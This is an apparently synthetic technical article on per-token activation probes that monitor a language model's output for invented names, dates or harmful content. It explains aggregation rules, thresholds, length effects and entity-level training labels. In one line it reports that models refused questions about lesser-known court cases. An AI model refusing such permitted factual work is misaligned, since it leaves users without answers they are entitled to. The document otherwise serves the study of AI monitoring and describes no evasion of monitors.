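# Per-Token Probes on Generated Text: From Token Scores to Verdicts on Whole Responses

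## Per-token probes and the rules that combine their scores

A per-token probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and scores every token the model writes. The score may estimate how likely the token is to belong to an invented name, a false date or a harmful instruction. Engineers use these probes to monitor text as a model generates it, because a probe takes far less compute to run than a second model that rereads the answer. A long answer yields hundreds or thousands of scores, but whoever acts on them has to make a single decision, whether to show the answer, withhold it, mark a phrase or call in a human reviewer. An aggregation rule combines the scores into one, and the choice of rule strongly affects which errors the system misses and how often it flags a sound answer.

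### How a model writes, and what a probe reads

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a token as a word or part of a word. A language model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the computation.

Between input and prediction lie the model's layers, often several dozen of them. At each position in the text the model maintains a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and every layer adds something to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update for one layer as

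$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where the attention part brings in information from earlier positions and the feed-forward part works on one position alone. After the last layer, a normalisation and a matrix multiplication turn the vector into the probabilities for the next token. The vector at one token after one layer is that token's hidden state. Because the model works from left to right, a hidden state can carry information about its own token and everything before it, but nothing about what comes after.

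A linear probe takes the hidden state $h_t$ of token $t$ at a chosen layer, multiplies each of its numbers by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

$$z_t = w \cdot h_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_t}}$$

The logit $z_t$ can be any real number, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, a logit of 3 becomes 0.95 and a logit of −3 becomes 0.05. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the logit measures how far a state lies along it. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to look for invented names, dates and citations, on a layer about 95% of the way through the model. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses layer 31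 of 80 instead.

The usual way to find $w$ and $b$ is logistic regression, which adjusts them until the probe's probabilities fit the labels on a set of examples as closely as possible. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares logistic regression with a probe that involves no fitting, whose direction is the mean hidden state of the positive examples minus the mean of the negative ones. Neither method changes the language model.

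A probe adds little computation when it reads the same model that writes the text. To write each token, the model must run the text through its layers (a forward pass), which already produces the hidden states the probe reads. The only additional computation is the probe's own, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. For Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters and hidden states of 8,192 numbers, McKenzie and colleagues count roughly 140 billion arithmetic operations per token for the model and 8,192 for a linear probe, a ratio of about 17 million to one. If a different model has to supply the hidden states, the operator must also run that model's entire forward pass.

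### Token, span and response

Suppose a user asks where and when Marie Curie was born, and a model answers, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1871." Warsaw is right, but the year should be 1867. Suppose the model splits this sentence into ten tokens, two of them for the year, and a probe for false content produces the invented logits below.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Token is itself wrong | Token lies in a wrong span |
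|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie | −4 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Curie | −3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| was | −5 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| born | −4 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| in | −4 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Warsaw | 1 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| in | −3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 71 | 3 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| . | −1 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |

We can check for errors in each token, each span (here "Marie Curie", "Warsaw" and "1871") or the whole response, and training labels exist at the same three levels. On the Curie sentence, strict token labels mark only "71" as wrong. Span labels mark "1871" as wrong and the two names as right. A response label is a single 1 for the entire sentence and doesn't show where the error is.

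Strict token labels are rare because annotators mark phrases, which someone must then convert into token labels. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) counts a word as hallucinated if more than half of its characters fall inside a marked phrase. Obeso and colleagues give each token in a span the span's label and each token outside a span 0, as in the last column of the table. The "18" is therefore labeled 1 although its digits are correct.

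Obeso and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with the phrase "born in 2002", where perhaps only the final "02" is false. To address it, part of their training objective scores each span by its highest-scoring token. This trains the probe to give a high score to at least one token in a wrong span and low scores to every token in a correct span.

Response labels take the least annotation, since a reader only has to decide whether the answer contains a problem anywhere. But they are coarser than the predictions a per-token probe makes in use. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026), each exchange between user and assistant has one label, harmful or not, but the goal is a prediction at every token as the text appears.

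Token scores can also identify spans. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the tokens whose scores exceed a threshold and joins neighbouring ones into a single span. With a threshold of 0 on the logit, this method flags "Warsaw" and "71" in the Curie sentence. "Warsaw" is a false alarm, and "71" covers only half of the wrong year.

### The aggregation rules

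To judge the whole sentence, we have to combine the ten logits into one number. The table gives the standard rules for an answer of $n$ tokens, with their values on the Curie sentence. The settings are $k = 2$, a window of $m = 2$ tokens, temperature $\phi = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and a threshold $\tau = 0$.

| Rule | Formula | What earns a high score | Curie sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $\max_t z_t$ | One high token anywhere | 3.0 |
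| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t z_t$ | Raised scores across the whole text | −2.0 |
| Mean of the top $k$ | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t \in K} z_t$, where $K$ holds the $k$ highest-scoring tokens | Several high tokens, wherever they stand | 2.0 |
| Max of rolling means | $\max_i \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} z_{i+j}$ | A run of neighbouring high tokens | 1.5 |
| Softmax-weighted mean | $\sum_t a_t z_t$, with $a_t = e^{z_t/\phi} / \sum_s e^{z_s/\phi}$ | High tokens, more strongly the lower $\phi$ is | 2.55 |
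| Attention-weighted mean | $\sum_t a_t (v \cdot h_t)$, with $a_t = e^{q \cdot h_t} / \sum_s e^{q \cdot h_s}$ | High values at the tokens to which a second, trained vector $q$ gives weight | 1.0 |
| Exponential moving average | $E_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha) E_{t-1}$ with $E_0 = 0$, then $\max_t E_t$ | High scores that follow closely on one another | 0.94 |
| Flag if any token passes | 1 if $z_t > \tau$ for some $t$, otherwise 0 | One token above the threshold | 1 |

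With a threshold of 0, the mean passes the sentence and every other rule blocks it, even though the probe is the same. The mean passes it because the scores of the nine unobjectionable tokens outweigh the score of the tenth.

The last rule in the table is equivalent to comparing the maximum score with $\tau$, because some token exceeds $\tau$ exactly when the highest-scoring token does. In this form, a system can raise the alarm before the answer is finished. The maximum never falls as an answer grows longer, so false alarms are more likely on long texts.

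The mean of the top $k$ and the max of rolling means both use scores from more than one token, but the top $k$ tokens can be anywhere in the response, while the tokens in a rolling window must be adjacent. In the Curie sentence, the top-2 mean combines "71" with "Warsaw", three tokens earlier, while the rolling mean has to pair "71" with its neighbour "18". He et al. combine the two methods by averaging the logits in windows of 16 tokens and then taking the mean of the $K$ highest windows. There is no standard window length, and McKenzie et al. use 40 tokens.

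The softmax rule moves from the maximum toward the mean as the temperature $\phi$ rises. At $\phi = 1$ the Curie sentence scores 2.55, close to its maximum. At $\phi = 5$, which McKenzie and colleagues use, the weights are more even and the same logits give −0.61, below the threshold. The term "softmax probe" therefore specifies a rule only when the temperature is given.

The softmax rule gives a token more weight the higher its score. The attention rule sets a token's weight with one vector, $q$, and its value with another, $v$, and training fits both together. A token with a low value can therefore still get substantial weight and pull the result down, as "Curie" does here. The 1.0 in the table is based on assumed weights of 0.4 each for "Warsaw" and "71" and 0.2 for "Curie", and on values assumed to equal the logits above.

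The exponential moving average suits text that is still being generated, because each update needs only the previous average and the new score. On the Curie sentence, it reaches 0.94 at "71" and falls to −0.03 at the full stop. Kramár and colleagues describe the version in the table, which keeps the highest value the average reached.

Applying the sigmoid before combining the token scores, rather than after, can change the result without anyone noticing. For the ten tokens, averaging the logits gives −2.0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.12, whereas averaging the probabilities gives 0.26. The order doesn't matter for the maximum, because the sigmoid never changes which token is highest.

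### Combining scores and pooling features

Every rule in the table scores tokens first and then combines the scores. Feature pooling instead merges the hidden states of many tokens into one vector and applies the probe to that vector once. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) define their linear probes this way in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, as $\theta \cdot \text{Agg}(A)$, where $A$ holds the hidden states of the text and Agg may be their mean, their maximum, a softmax-weighted sum or the last token's state.

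For the mean and a fixed linear probe the order is irrelevant, because

$$w \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_t h_t\Big) + b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t (w \cdot h_t + b).$$

Authors can describe the "mean probe" as averaging token scores or as scoring the averaged state. Bajwa and Poesio score each token and average the scores, which also lets them display a heat map of the text. The equality fails when the probe contains a non-linear step. It also assumes the same $w$, and a direction fitted to averaged states will generally differ from one fitted to single tokens. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) therefore re-estimates its direction when it moves from last-token states to averaged ones.

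Scoring each token and taking the maximum score gives a different detector from taking the maximum of each hidden-state coordinate and scoring the result. Suppose a probe has weights (1, 1) and no constant, and two tokens have hidden states (2, 0) and (0, 2). Each token scores 2, so the maximum score is 2. Taking the largest value in each coordinate first gives (2, 2), which scores 4 and is not the hidden state of either token.

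*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compares both approaches. Its mean and last-token probes fit a classifier to pooled features, while its rolling probe scores every token, averages the scores in 16-token windows and keeps the highest average.

### Thresholds and the counting of errors

A detector flags an item when its score is above a threshold. Suppose 20 of 100 responses contain an error, and at some threshold the detector flags 16 of those 20 and 8 of the 80 error-free responses. Recall is the share of responses with an error that it flags, 16 of 20 or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of error-free responses that it flags, 8 of 80 or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged responses that contain an error, 16 of 24 or 67%.

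Precision depends on how common errors are. If only 10 responses in 1,000 contain an error, a probe with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate gives 8 correct flags and 99 false ones, so its precision is about 7%. Many researchers build test sets in which half the responses contain errors, and precision measured on those sets does not carry over to ordinary traffic.

Lowering a detector's threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, so one pair of these figures describes the detector at only one threshold. The AUC (also AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. Bajwa and Poesio define it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three bad responses (the positives) score 3.0, 1.2 and 0.4, and four good ones score 2.0, 0.5, −1 and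 −2. The bad response scores higher in nine of the twelve possible bad-good pairs, so the AUC is 9/12, or 0.75.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can hide differences that matter in use. A second detector could score all three bad responses below the highest good one and above the other three good ones. It would also rank nine of the twelve pairs correctly. If no false alarms are allowed, the first detector catches one of the three bad responses and the second catches none. If one false alarm among the four good responses is allowed, the first catches two and the second catches all three.

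For this reason, many monitoring studies also report recall at a fixed false positive rate, commonly 1%. They set the threshold so that it flags 1% of good items, then measure the share of bad items that score above it. A detector that flags 430 of 1,000 bad responses at that threshold has 43% recall. The measurement needs many good items, because with only 50, a single false alarm is a 2% false positive rate.

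Any report of these measures must say what the items are. On the Curie sentence, with a threshold of 0 on the logit, the probe flags "Warsaw" and "71". Under strict token labels, only "71" is wrong, so recall is 1 of 1, precision is 1 of 2 and the false positive rate is 1 of 9. If "18" inherits the label of its span, recall falls to 1 of 2 and the false positive rate becomes 1 of 8. If the items are spans, each scored by its highest token, the probe finds the one wrong span and wrongly flags one of the two correct ones, a false positive rate of 50%. If the item is the whole response, the maximum score correctly flags it as containing an error.

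## How response length changes false alarms and missed errors: a worked calculation

The Curie sentence has ten tokens, but the answers that probes monitor are often a hundred times longer. The same error, scored by the same probe, can affect the overall score of a short answer and a long one very differently. We can calculate the difference in a constructed example. Every ordinary token scores −2. The faulty response contains one five-token error, and each token in the error scores +4. The clean response contains no error, but one token, perhaps a rare technical term, scores +5. Each response has a 50-token and a 1,000-token version, which differ only in the number of ordinary tokens.

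### The same error in 50 tokens and in 1,000

The settings are a window of 16 tokens, a softmax temperature of 1 and a moving average with $\alpha = 0.5$.

| Rule | Faulty, 50 tokens | Clean, 50 tokens | Faulty, 1,000 tokens | Clean, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Mean | −1.40 | −1.86 | −1.970 | −1.993 |
| Mean of the top 10% | 4.0 | −0.6 | −1.70 | −1.93 |
| Max of 16-token rolling means | −0.125 | −1.56 | −0.125 | −1.56 |
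| Softmax-weighted mean | 3.87 | 4.70 | 2.02 | 1.66 |
| Highest moving average | 3.81 | 1.50 | 3.81 | 1.50 |

In the short faulty response, the error tokens add up to 20 and the 45 ordinary tokens to −90, so the mean is −70/50 = −1.4. In the long one, with 995 ordinary tokens, the mean is (20 − 1,990)/1,000 = −1.97. At a length of $n$ tokens, the faulty response's mean exceeds the clean one's by $23/n$, which is 0.46 at 50 tokens and 0.023 at 1,000. A threshold of −1.6 separates the short pair but flags neither long response. Any threshold low enough to flag the long faulty response also flags the short clean one, which has a higher mean.

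The top-10% mean fails the same way. In a 50-token response it averages five tokens, exactly the length of the error, but in a 1,000-token response it averages 100, of which 95 are ordinary. If we fixed $k$ at five, the scores would be 4.0 and −0.6 at both lengths. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, used a top-10% mean when they tested HaMI, a hallucination detector that learns from response labels.

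The maximum has the opposite problem. Length doesn't dilute it, but the clean response scores higher than the faulty one, so every threshold that catches the error also blocks the clean response. The rolling mean does better. Its highest-scoring window on the faulty response contains the five error tokens and eleven ordinary ones, for a mean of (20 − 22)/16 = −0.125. On the clean response, the highest mean is (5 − 30)/16, about −1.56. A threshold of −1 separates both pairs, but a threshold of 0, the natural choice for a single logit, would miss the error.

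With softmax weights, each ordinary token counts for little, but 995 of them together hold a third of the total weight in the long faulty response. They hold nearly half in the long clean one, which is why the order of the two flips between 50 and 1,000 tokens. (The attention-weighted mean has no row because its weights depend on a trained vector.)

Averaging the eight highest windows, as He and colleagues do, does not change the scores in the example. Because windows overlap, one stray token appears in 16 of them, including the top eight windows of the clean response, so the rule still gives −1.56 against −0.125. He and colleagues also train the probe with this rule, but the example uses fixed scores and so cannot show the effect of that training.

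The calculation so far assumes that a longer answer contains no more errors than a short one. If errors instead occur at a steady rate, the 1,000-token response has twenty of them. Then 100 tokens score +4, 900 score −2, and the mean is −1.4 again. The mean measures what share of the text looks suspicious, so it suits a property spread over a whole conversation but not a single invented citation.

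Measurements on real answers are mixed, as expected if real texts lie between these two cases. Fujikawa and Sato compared mean and maximum pooling on LongFact, a set of prompts for long factual answers, with limits of 256 and 1,024 tokens. They pooled features, so their comparison doesn't exactly match the calculation above. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, the AUC was 0.669 for the mean and 0.750 for the maximum at the lower limit, and 0.728 and 0.849 at the higher limit, so the gap widened from 8.1 to 12.1 points. It also widened for Llama-3.3-70B, from 2.8 to 4.6 points, but barely changed for Llama-3.1-8B, whose answers averaged only 391 tokens under the higher limit. Dilution would explain this pattern, and Fujikawa and Sato prove that averaging also weakens the training signal from a sparse error. But the two settings also differ in prompts and label balance, and at the higher limit the 70B detector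 had only 35 hallucinated responses to train on. Fujikawa and Sato decline to attribute the changes to length.

### The mean when scores vary

Real ordinary tokens don't all score −2. Let their scores, and those of the error tokens, vary independently around the values above, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of $n$ tokens then has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the error raises it by $30/n$. Measured in standard deviations, the error stands out by

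$$\frac{30/n}{1/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{30}{\sqrt{n}},$$

which is 4.2 at 50 tokens and 0.95 at 1,000. If we set the threshold separately at each length so that 1% of clean responses exceed it, the mean catches about 97% of the short faulty responses and 8% of the long ones.

Correlation between tokens makes this worse. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025), which studies averages of token probabilities as a training reward, finds that the contribution of a few informative tokens shrinks as $1/\sqrt{t}$ over $t$ tokens when the noise is independent, and as $1/t$ when it is positively correlated. Averaging over more tokens does not cancel a disturbance they all share, such as a topic that raises every score.

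A threshold that stays the same at all lengths brings a second error. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, work out the size of this drift for detectors of AI-written text that average a statistic over tokens. These detectors are not probes, but the arithmetic carries over to any mean. If a threshold gives a false positive rate of $\alpha$ per text at length $n_0$, and the average score of a harmless token doesn't depend on length, the rate at length $n$ is

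$$\alpha(n) = 1 - \Phi\left(z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{n/n_0}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $z_{1-\alpha}$ the point that a standard normal value exceeds with probability $\alpha$. A threshold that flags 1% of clean 1,000-token responses would flag 30% of clean 50-token ones, because short averages scatter more widely. In the other direction, a threshold set on 50-token responses would flag almost no clean 1,000-token response, and almost no faulty one either.

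Janga and Zhan tested the formula on real detectors with thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate at 200 tokens. Binoculars, which compares two language models' predictions of a text, flagged 29.4% of 10-token human texts, while a detector based on plain log-likelihood flagged 1.0%. The log-likelihood detector's average score on human text fell from −3.46 at 200 tokens to −5.48 at 10, because a model has little context to predict from at the start of a text. This drop outweighed the wider spread of scores. A probe's scores may also drift with position, so the direction of the error has to be measured for each probe.

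### False alarms under the maximum

For the maximum, every additional token is another chance of a false alarm. Go back to the stray tokens and suppose that each ordinary token has a 0.1% chance of being one, independently of the others. The probability that a clean response of $n$ tokens contains at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n.$$

This gives a false alarm rate of 9.5% for harmless responses of 100 tokens, 63% at 1,000 and 98% at 4,000. If the maximum token score decides the verdict, a probe that is wrong on only one harmless token in a thousand would block nearly every long harmless answer.

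To keep the false alarm rate at 1% per response of $n$ tokens, the per-token rate $p$ must satisfy $1 - (1-p)^n = 0.01$, so $p = 1 - 0.99^{1/n}$, or roughly $0.01/n$. At 1,000 tokens that is about 0.00001, or one false alarm in 100,000 harmless tokens. Checking a rate this low takes a lot of data, since a million harmless tokens would produce only about ten alarms. Itkin (2026) makes the same calculation in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* for answers of about 120 tokens and gets a per-token rate near 0.0001, which is one reason he counts false alarms per token over a continuous stream.

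How much the threshold must rise with length depends on the distribution of token scores. If scores are normal with a mean of about −2 and a standard deviation of 1, a 1% false-alarm rate per response needs a threshold of about 1.5 at 50 tokens, 2.3 at 1,000 and 2.6 at 4,000. The threshold rises slowly because the largest of $n$ standard normal values grows like $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, as Walther (2021) explains in *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values*. An error whose tokens score +4 exceeds all three thresholds. If an error's five tokens score +0.5 on average, thresholding the maximum catches 55% of such errors at 50 tokens and 18% at 1,000.

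This result fails when clean text contains stray tokens that score +5. These scores lie seven standard deviations above the ordinary score, which a normal distribution practically never produces, and any threshold that excludes them also excludes the errors at +4. Köhne and Mies (2025) prove in *At the edge of Donsker's Theorem* that noise with only slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution can invalidate a standard detection test calibrated for normal noise. Thresholds for a maximum should therefore be based on the highest scores a probe gives to clean text rather than on a fitted normal distribution.

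### Why neighbouring scores reduce the number of chances

The 63% figure assumes that the probe's errors on different tokens are independent, but they are correlated. Whatever raised the score of one token is often still present in the hidden state of the next. A technical term may be split into several tokens that all get high scores. Probes trained on span labels also learn to give neighbouring tokens similar scores.

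Itkin measured the correlation between neighbouring token scores on clean text from RAGTruth, a collection of generated answers with hand-marked hallucinations. It was 0.94 and persisted over roughly 22 tokens. His scores come from a recurrent network, which smooths over time by design and takes text statistics and output probabilities as inputs, without hidden states. A linear probe would probably show weaker correlation, but the figure gives an idea of how strong it can get.

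The extremal index, $\theta$, is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how dependence between values affects their maximum. Lebedev (2020) explains in *Extremal Indices in the Series Scheme and their Applications* that the maximum of $n$ dependent values grows like the maximum of $\theta n$ independent ones, and that values above a high level come in clusters of average size $1/\theta$. If false alarms come in clusters of five tokens on average, $\theta$ is 0.2, and a 1,000-token response has about as many chances of a false alarm as 200 independent tokens.

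| Clean response | Chance of a false alarm, independent tokens | Chance of a false alarm, runs of five | Per-token rate for 1% per response, independent tokens | Per-token rate for 1% per response, runs of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 9.5% | 2.0% | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 tokens | 63% | 18% | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |
| 4,000 tokens | 98% | 55% | 0.0000025 | 0.0000126 |

*The Extremal Index and the Maximum of a Dependent Stationary Pulse Load* (2015) recommends calculating the independent case first for engineering loads, then correcting it with an estimate of $\theta$. We can roughly estimate $\theta$ for a probe by applying the probe to clean text and dividing the number of separate runs of flagged tokens by the number of flagged tokens.

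The figure for independent tokens is therefore a rough upper limit. Lebedev showed that, for long stationary sequences, the maximum of dependent scores is never larger in distribution than the maximum of independent ones. Differences between responses also lower the share with a false alarm. If half of all responses had a per-token rate of 0.2% and the other half none, the average would still be 0.1%, yet only 43% of 1,000-token responses would contain a false alarm instead of 63%. But all of those alarms would fall on one half of the users, whose clean answers would be flagged 86% of the time. The limit holds only while the per-token rate in use matches the rate in testing. Kramár and colleagues found that probes with softmax-weighted attention overtriggered on long contexts.

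### Windows longer or shorter than the error

Averaging over a window lowers the noise and leaves fewer chances of a false alarm, because 1,000 tokens contain only about $1{,}000/w$ non-overlapping windows of $w$ tokens. Walther shows that in error-free text of $n$ tokens, the highest-scoring of these windows is about $\sqrt{2\ln(n/w)}$ standard deviations above average. A window containing an error has to score clearly above that level for the error to be detected. The table compares the five-token error at +4 with a forty-token error whose tokens each score 0, such as a false explanation that raises every token's score a little. Heights are in standard deviations above an ordinary window, for a response of 1,000 tokens with normal noise.

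| Window length | Best ordinary window, roughly | Five-token error at +4 | Forty-token error at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the maximum) | 3.7 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 13.4 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| 40 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 12.6 |
| 1,000 (the mean) | 0 | 0.95 | 2.5 |

An error stands out most when the window is the same length as the error. A longer window adds ordinary tokens, and Köhne and Mies show that this multiplies the squared signal strength by the ratio of error length to window length. For the five-token error, a 16-token window keeps 5/16 of the squared strength, and the 40-token window that McKenzie and colleagues use keeps 1/8. A window that is too short covers only part of the error. The maximum token score would miss the forty-token passage, since single tokens two standard deviations above the mean are common in a long response.

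We can use the same model to calculate how strong an error must be to be detected. With a window that matches a five-token error, Walther's detection limit is about 1.0 standard deviation above the ordinary score for each error token in a 50-token response, and 1.5 in a 1,000-token one. These limits are for large samples and are somewhat optimistic for texts this short. With the mean, a 50% chance of detection at a 1% false-alarm rate requires 3.3 standard deviations at 50 tokens and 14.7 at 1,000. Making the response 20 times longer therefore raises the required strength by a factor of about 1.5 for a well-matched window and 4.5 for the mean.

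Averaging over a window protects against stray high-scoring tokens only if they are isolated. Suppose a harmless chemical name splits into five tokens that each score +5. A five-token window over the name also scores 5, which is higher than the real error's score. When stray high scores cluster, taking the maximum token score produces fewer separate false alarms, but the clusters can cause false alarms in the windowed score.

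Since errors vary in length, one might scan with windows of several lengths at once. A single threshold favours the shortest windows, which produce the highest scores by chance. Walther reviews a correction that gives each window length its own threshold, and reports that searching over all lengths then loses little power compared with knowing the right length in advance. The simplest form of the correction overcompensates at realistic sample sizes and loses power for very short windows. A more robust version, the blocked scan, groups windows whose lengths are within a factor of two and simulates a threshold for each group, which gives about ten groups for 1,000 tokens.

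### Calibrating on whole responses

Engineers can avoid estimating $\theta$ or the shape of the score distribution by calibrating the threshold on whole responses. They run the probe and the aggregation rule on a set of clean responses, then set the threshold so that 1% of the final scores lie above it. Those scores already reflect the effects of correlation, stray tokens and chemical names.

Conformal prediction, a method that turns ranks into error guarantees, sets the threshold from the scores of $m$ clean responses. For a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at rank $\lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ from the bottom. With 999 responses and a 1% target, that is the 990th score, or the tenth from the top. With fewer than 99 responses, the rank exceeds $m$ and no finite threshold can guarantee a 1% rate. The guarantee also assumes that future clean responses resemble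 the calibration set. Most of the work is establishing that the calibration responses are clean, because somebody has to check every claim in a long answer, and any error they miss pushes the threshold up.

Pooling all lengths in one calibration set hides the difference in false-alarm rates between short and long responses. Suppose half the clean responses have 50 tokens and half have 1,000, token scores are independent, and each response's score is its maximum token score. A threshold that flags 1% of clean responses overall then flags about 0.1% of the short ones and 1.9% of the long ones.

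### Thresholds that depend on length

The fix is to calibrate a separate threshold for each range of lengths. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025) do this for detectors of AI-written text in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*. They sort human-written calibration texts into length intervals of equal width, compute a conformal threshold for each interval, and judge a new text by the threshold for its length. Longer texts tended to score higher in their detectors, so with a single threshold the detectors missed short AI-written texts.

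The method controls false alarms as promised. Over 300 random splits of their data, Janga and Zhan found average false positive rates between 4.93% and 5.02% for a 5% target, for three detectors at six lengths from 10 to 200 tokens. The rate in individual splits varied by about 1.7 points either way. The length intervals have to be narrow, though. When they pooled lengths of 10 to 100 tokens under one threshold, the rate for Binoculars ranged from 10.6% on the shortest texts to 1.4% on the longest.

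More length intervals require more data. Ten intervals with 1,000 clean responses each take 10,000 checked responses, and very long answers, where the maximum gives the most false alarms, are often the rarest. Scores also shift with factors other than length, such as the source of the text. At 50 tokens, the log-likelihood threshold that Janga and Zhan calibrated on a mixture of sources flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news items.

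Calibration also cannot add evidence that the scores lack. With correct thresholds, Binoculars caught 10.5% of machine-written texts at 10 tokens and 59.1% at 200. Janga and Zhan therefore let the system return no verdict at lengths where estimated recall falls below a chosen floor. With a floor of 80%, it abstained at every length they tested. The fall from 97% to 8% in the constructed example suggests that a probe that averages token scores would instead be weakest on long responses, so abstaining there would leave the longest answers unmonitored.

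### Judging each span instead of the response

Scoring short spans instead of the whole response reduces the length problem. In the example, the five error tokens average +4 whether 45 or 995 ordinary tokens surround them. If the stray token belongs to a correct three-token name, that name averages (5 − 2 − 2)/3 = 0.33, so any threshold between 0.33 and 4 gives the right answer at both lengths. But the five-token average helps only if the system correctly finds where each span begins and ends.

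The false alarm rate is then measured per span, so it doesn't grow with the length of the answer, although the number of false alarms still does. At a 1% false positive rate per span, a clean 1,000-token answer with 40 independent spans has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. A reader can look past one wrongly highlighted date. But if the system withholds the whole answer whenever any span is flagged, its decision again depends on the maximum score, now taken over 40 spans instead of 1,000 tokens.

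## Flagging invented names, dates and citations in long answers

Judging spans requires first deciding which stretches of text count as spans. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues chose entities: people, organisations, places, dates, quantities and references. An entity counts as hallucinated if it is made up or wrong in the sentence where it appears. They judge this against web search results, not against documents supplied by the user.

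### Why entities, and where the labels come from

Much of the work on long answers checks claims rather than entities. A language model splits the answer into short standalone statements, and a search tool or a second model checks each one. Because the statements are paraphrased, they no longer line up with the tokens of the original text. A claim is also complete only when its sentence has ended. The probes in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* read hidden states and use up to a hundred times less computation than methods that sample many answers, but they give one score per claim. An entity has a first and a last token in the original text, so every token can be labeled and a probe can flag an invented entity mid-sentence. *HalluEntity* provides a dataset of such labels and uses it to compare detectors based on the model's own uncertainty.

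To train a probe, Obeso and colleagues needed answers with many checkable details, but LongFact, an existing set of prompts for long factual answers, often drew vague and generic text from the models. They therefore built LongFact++, which is ten times larger. For most of it, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet listed 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA, and a model wrote 20 questions on each. The remaining prompts ask for biographies (500), research overviews with references throughout (about 1,000) and the background of landmark US court cases (500). They used landmark cases because the models often refused to answer questions about less famous ones, and refusals are of little use for training a probe.

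Five open models answered prompts from the two sets. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B each wrote 8,000 long answers for training, and Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B wrote 2,000 each. Claude Sonnet 4, with access to web search, was instructed to copy out the minimal text of each entity in every answer, look it up, and label it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". An entity has to be right in context as well as real, so the "1871" in the Curie sentence would fail even though the year exists. Claude was also told to overlook small technicalities and look for things the model had plainly made up.

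The annotator is itself a language model and sometimes reported entities that the answer did not contain. Obeso and colleagues discarded any span that did not match the answer word for word. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* instead describes restoring paraphrased annotations to the original wording and having one critic model review each output several times to reduce the effect of mistakes in any single review.

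The remaining labels could still be wrong, so Obeso and colleagues checked them in three ways. People verified 50 randomly chosen spans without seeing Claude's labels, and their judgments matched 84% of those labels. With a sample of 50, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%, and the check cannot detect errors that Claude never marked.

For the second check, a model rewrote Wikipedia passages as dialogue, and a model then inserted 904 subtle errors into 100 of these texts, such as a changed date or a misattributed quotation. The annotation pipeline picked out 729 of the errors (80.6%) and labelled all of them as unsupported or unverifiable. It also did not label 15.8% of the entities it extracted from the unchanged text as "Supported". Wikipedia facts are easy to look up, so both rates are probably worse on real answers.

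The third check used the stronger Claude Opus 4 instead of Claude Sonnet 4 to annotate 224 test answers, and the probes' measured AUC rose by about 0.01. This supports the choice of annotator, but two models from the same company may well share mistakes.

### The loss, term by term

Training adjusts the probe to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the predictions move away from the labels. The basic ingredient is binary cross-entropy, $\ell(y, p)$, which equals $-\ln p$ when the label $y$ is 1 and $-\ln(1-p)$ when it is 0. A confident mistake costs far more than a hesitant one. Leaving out constants for averaging, the probe's loss is

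$$L = (1-\omega)\sum_i a_i\,\ell(y_i, p_i) \;+\; \omega \sum_s \ell\big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\big).$$

The first sum runs over all tokens $i$ and compares each token's probability with its label. The weight $a_i$ is 10 for tokens inside an annotated entity and 1 for all others, partly because the annotator, Claude, misses some entities. An invented name that Claude overlooked has the label 0, and the low weight keeps the penalty small if the probe scores it high.

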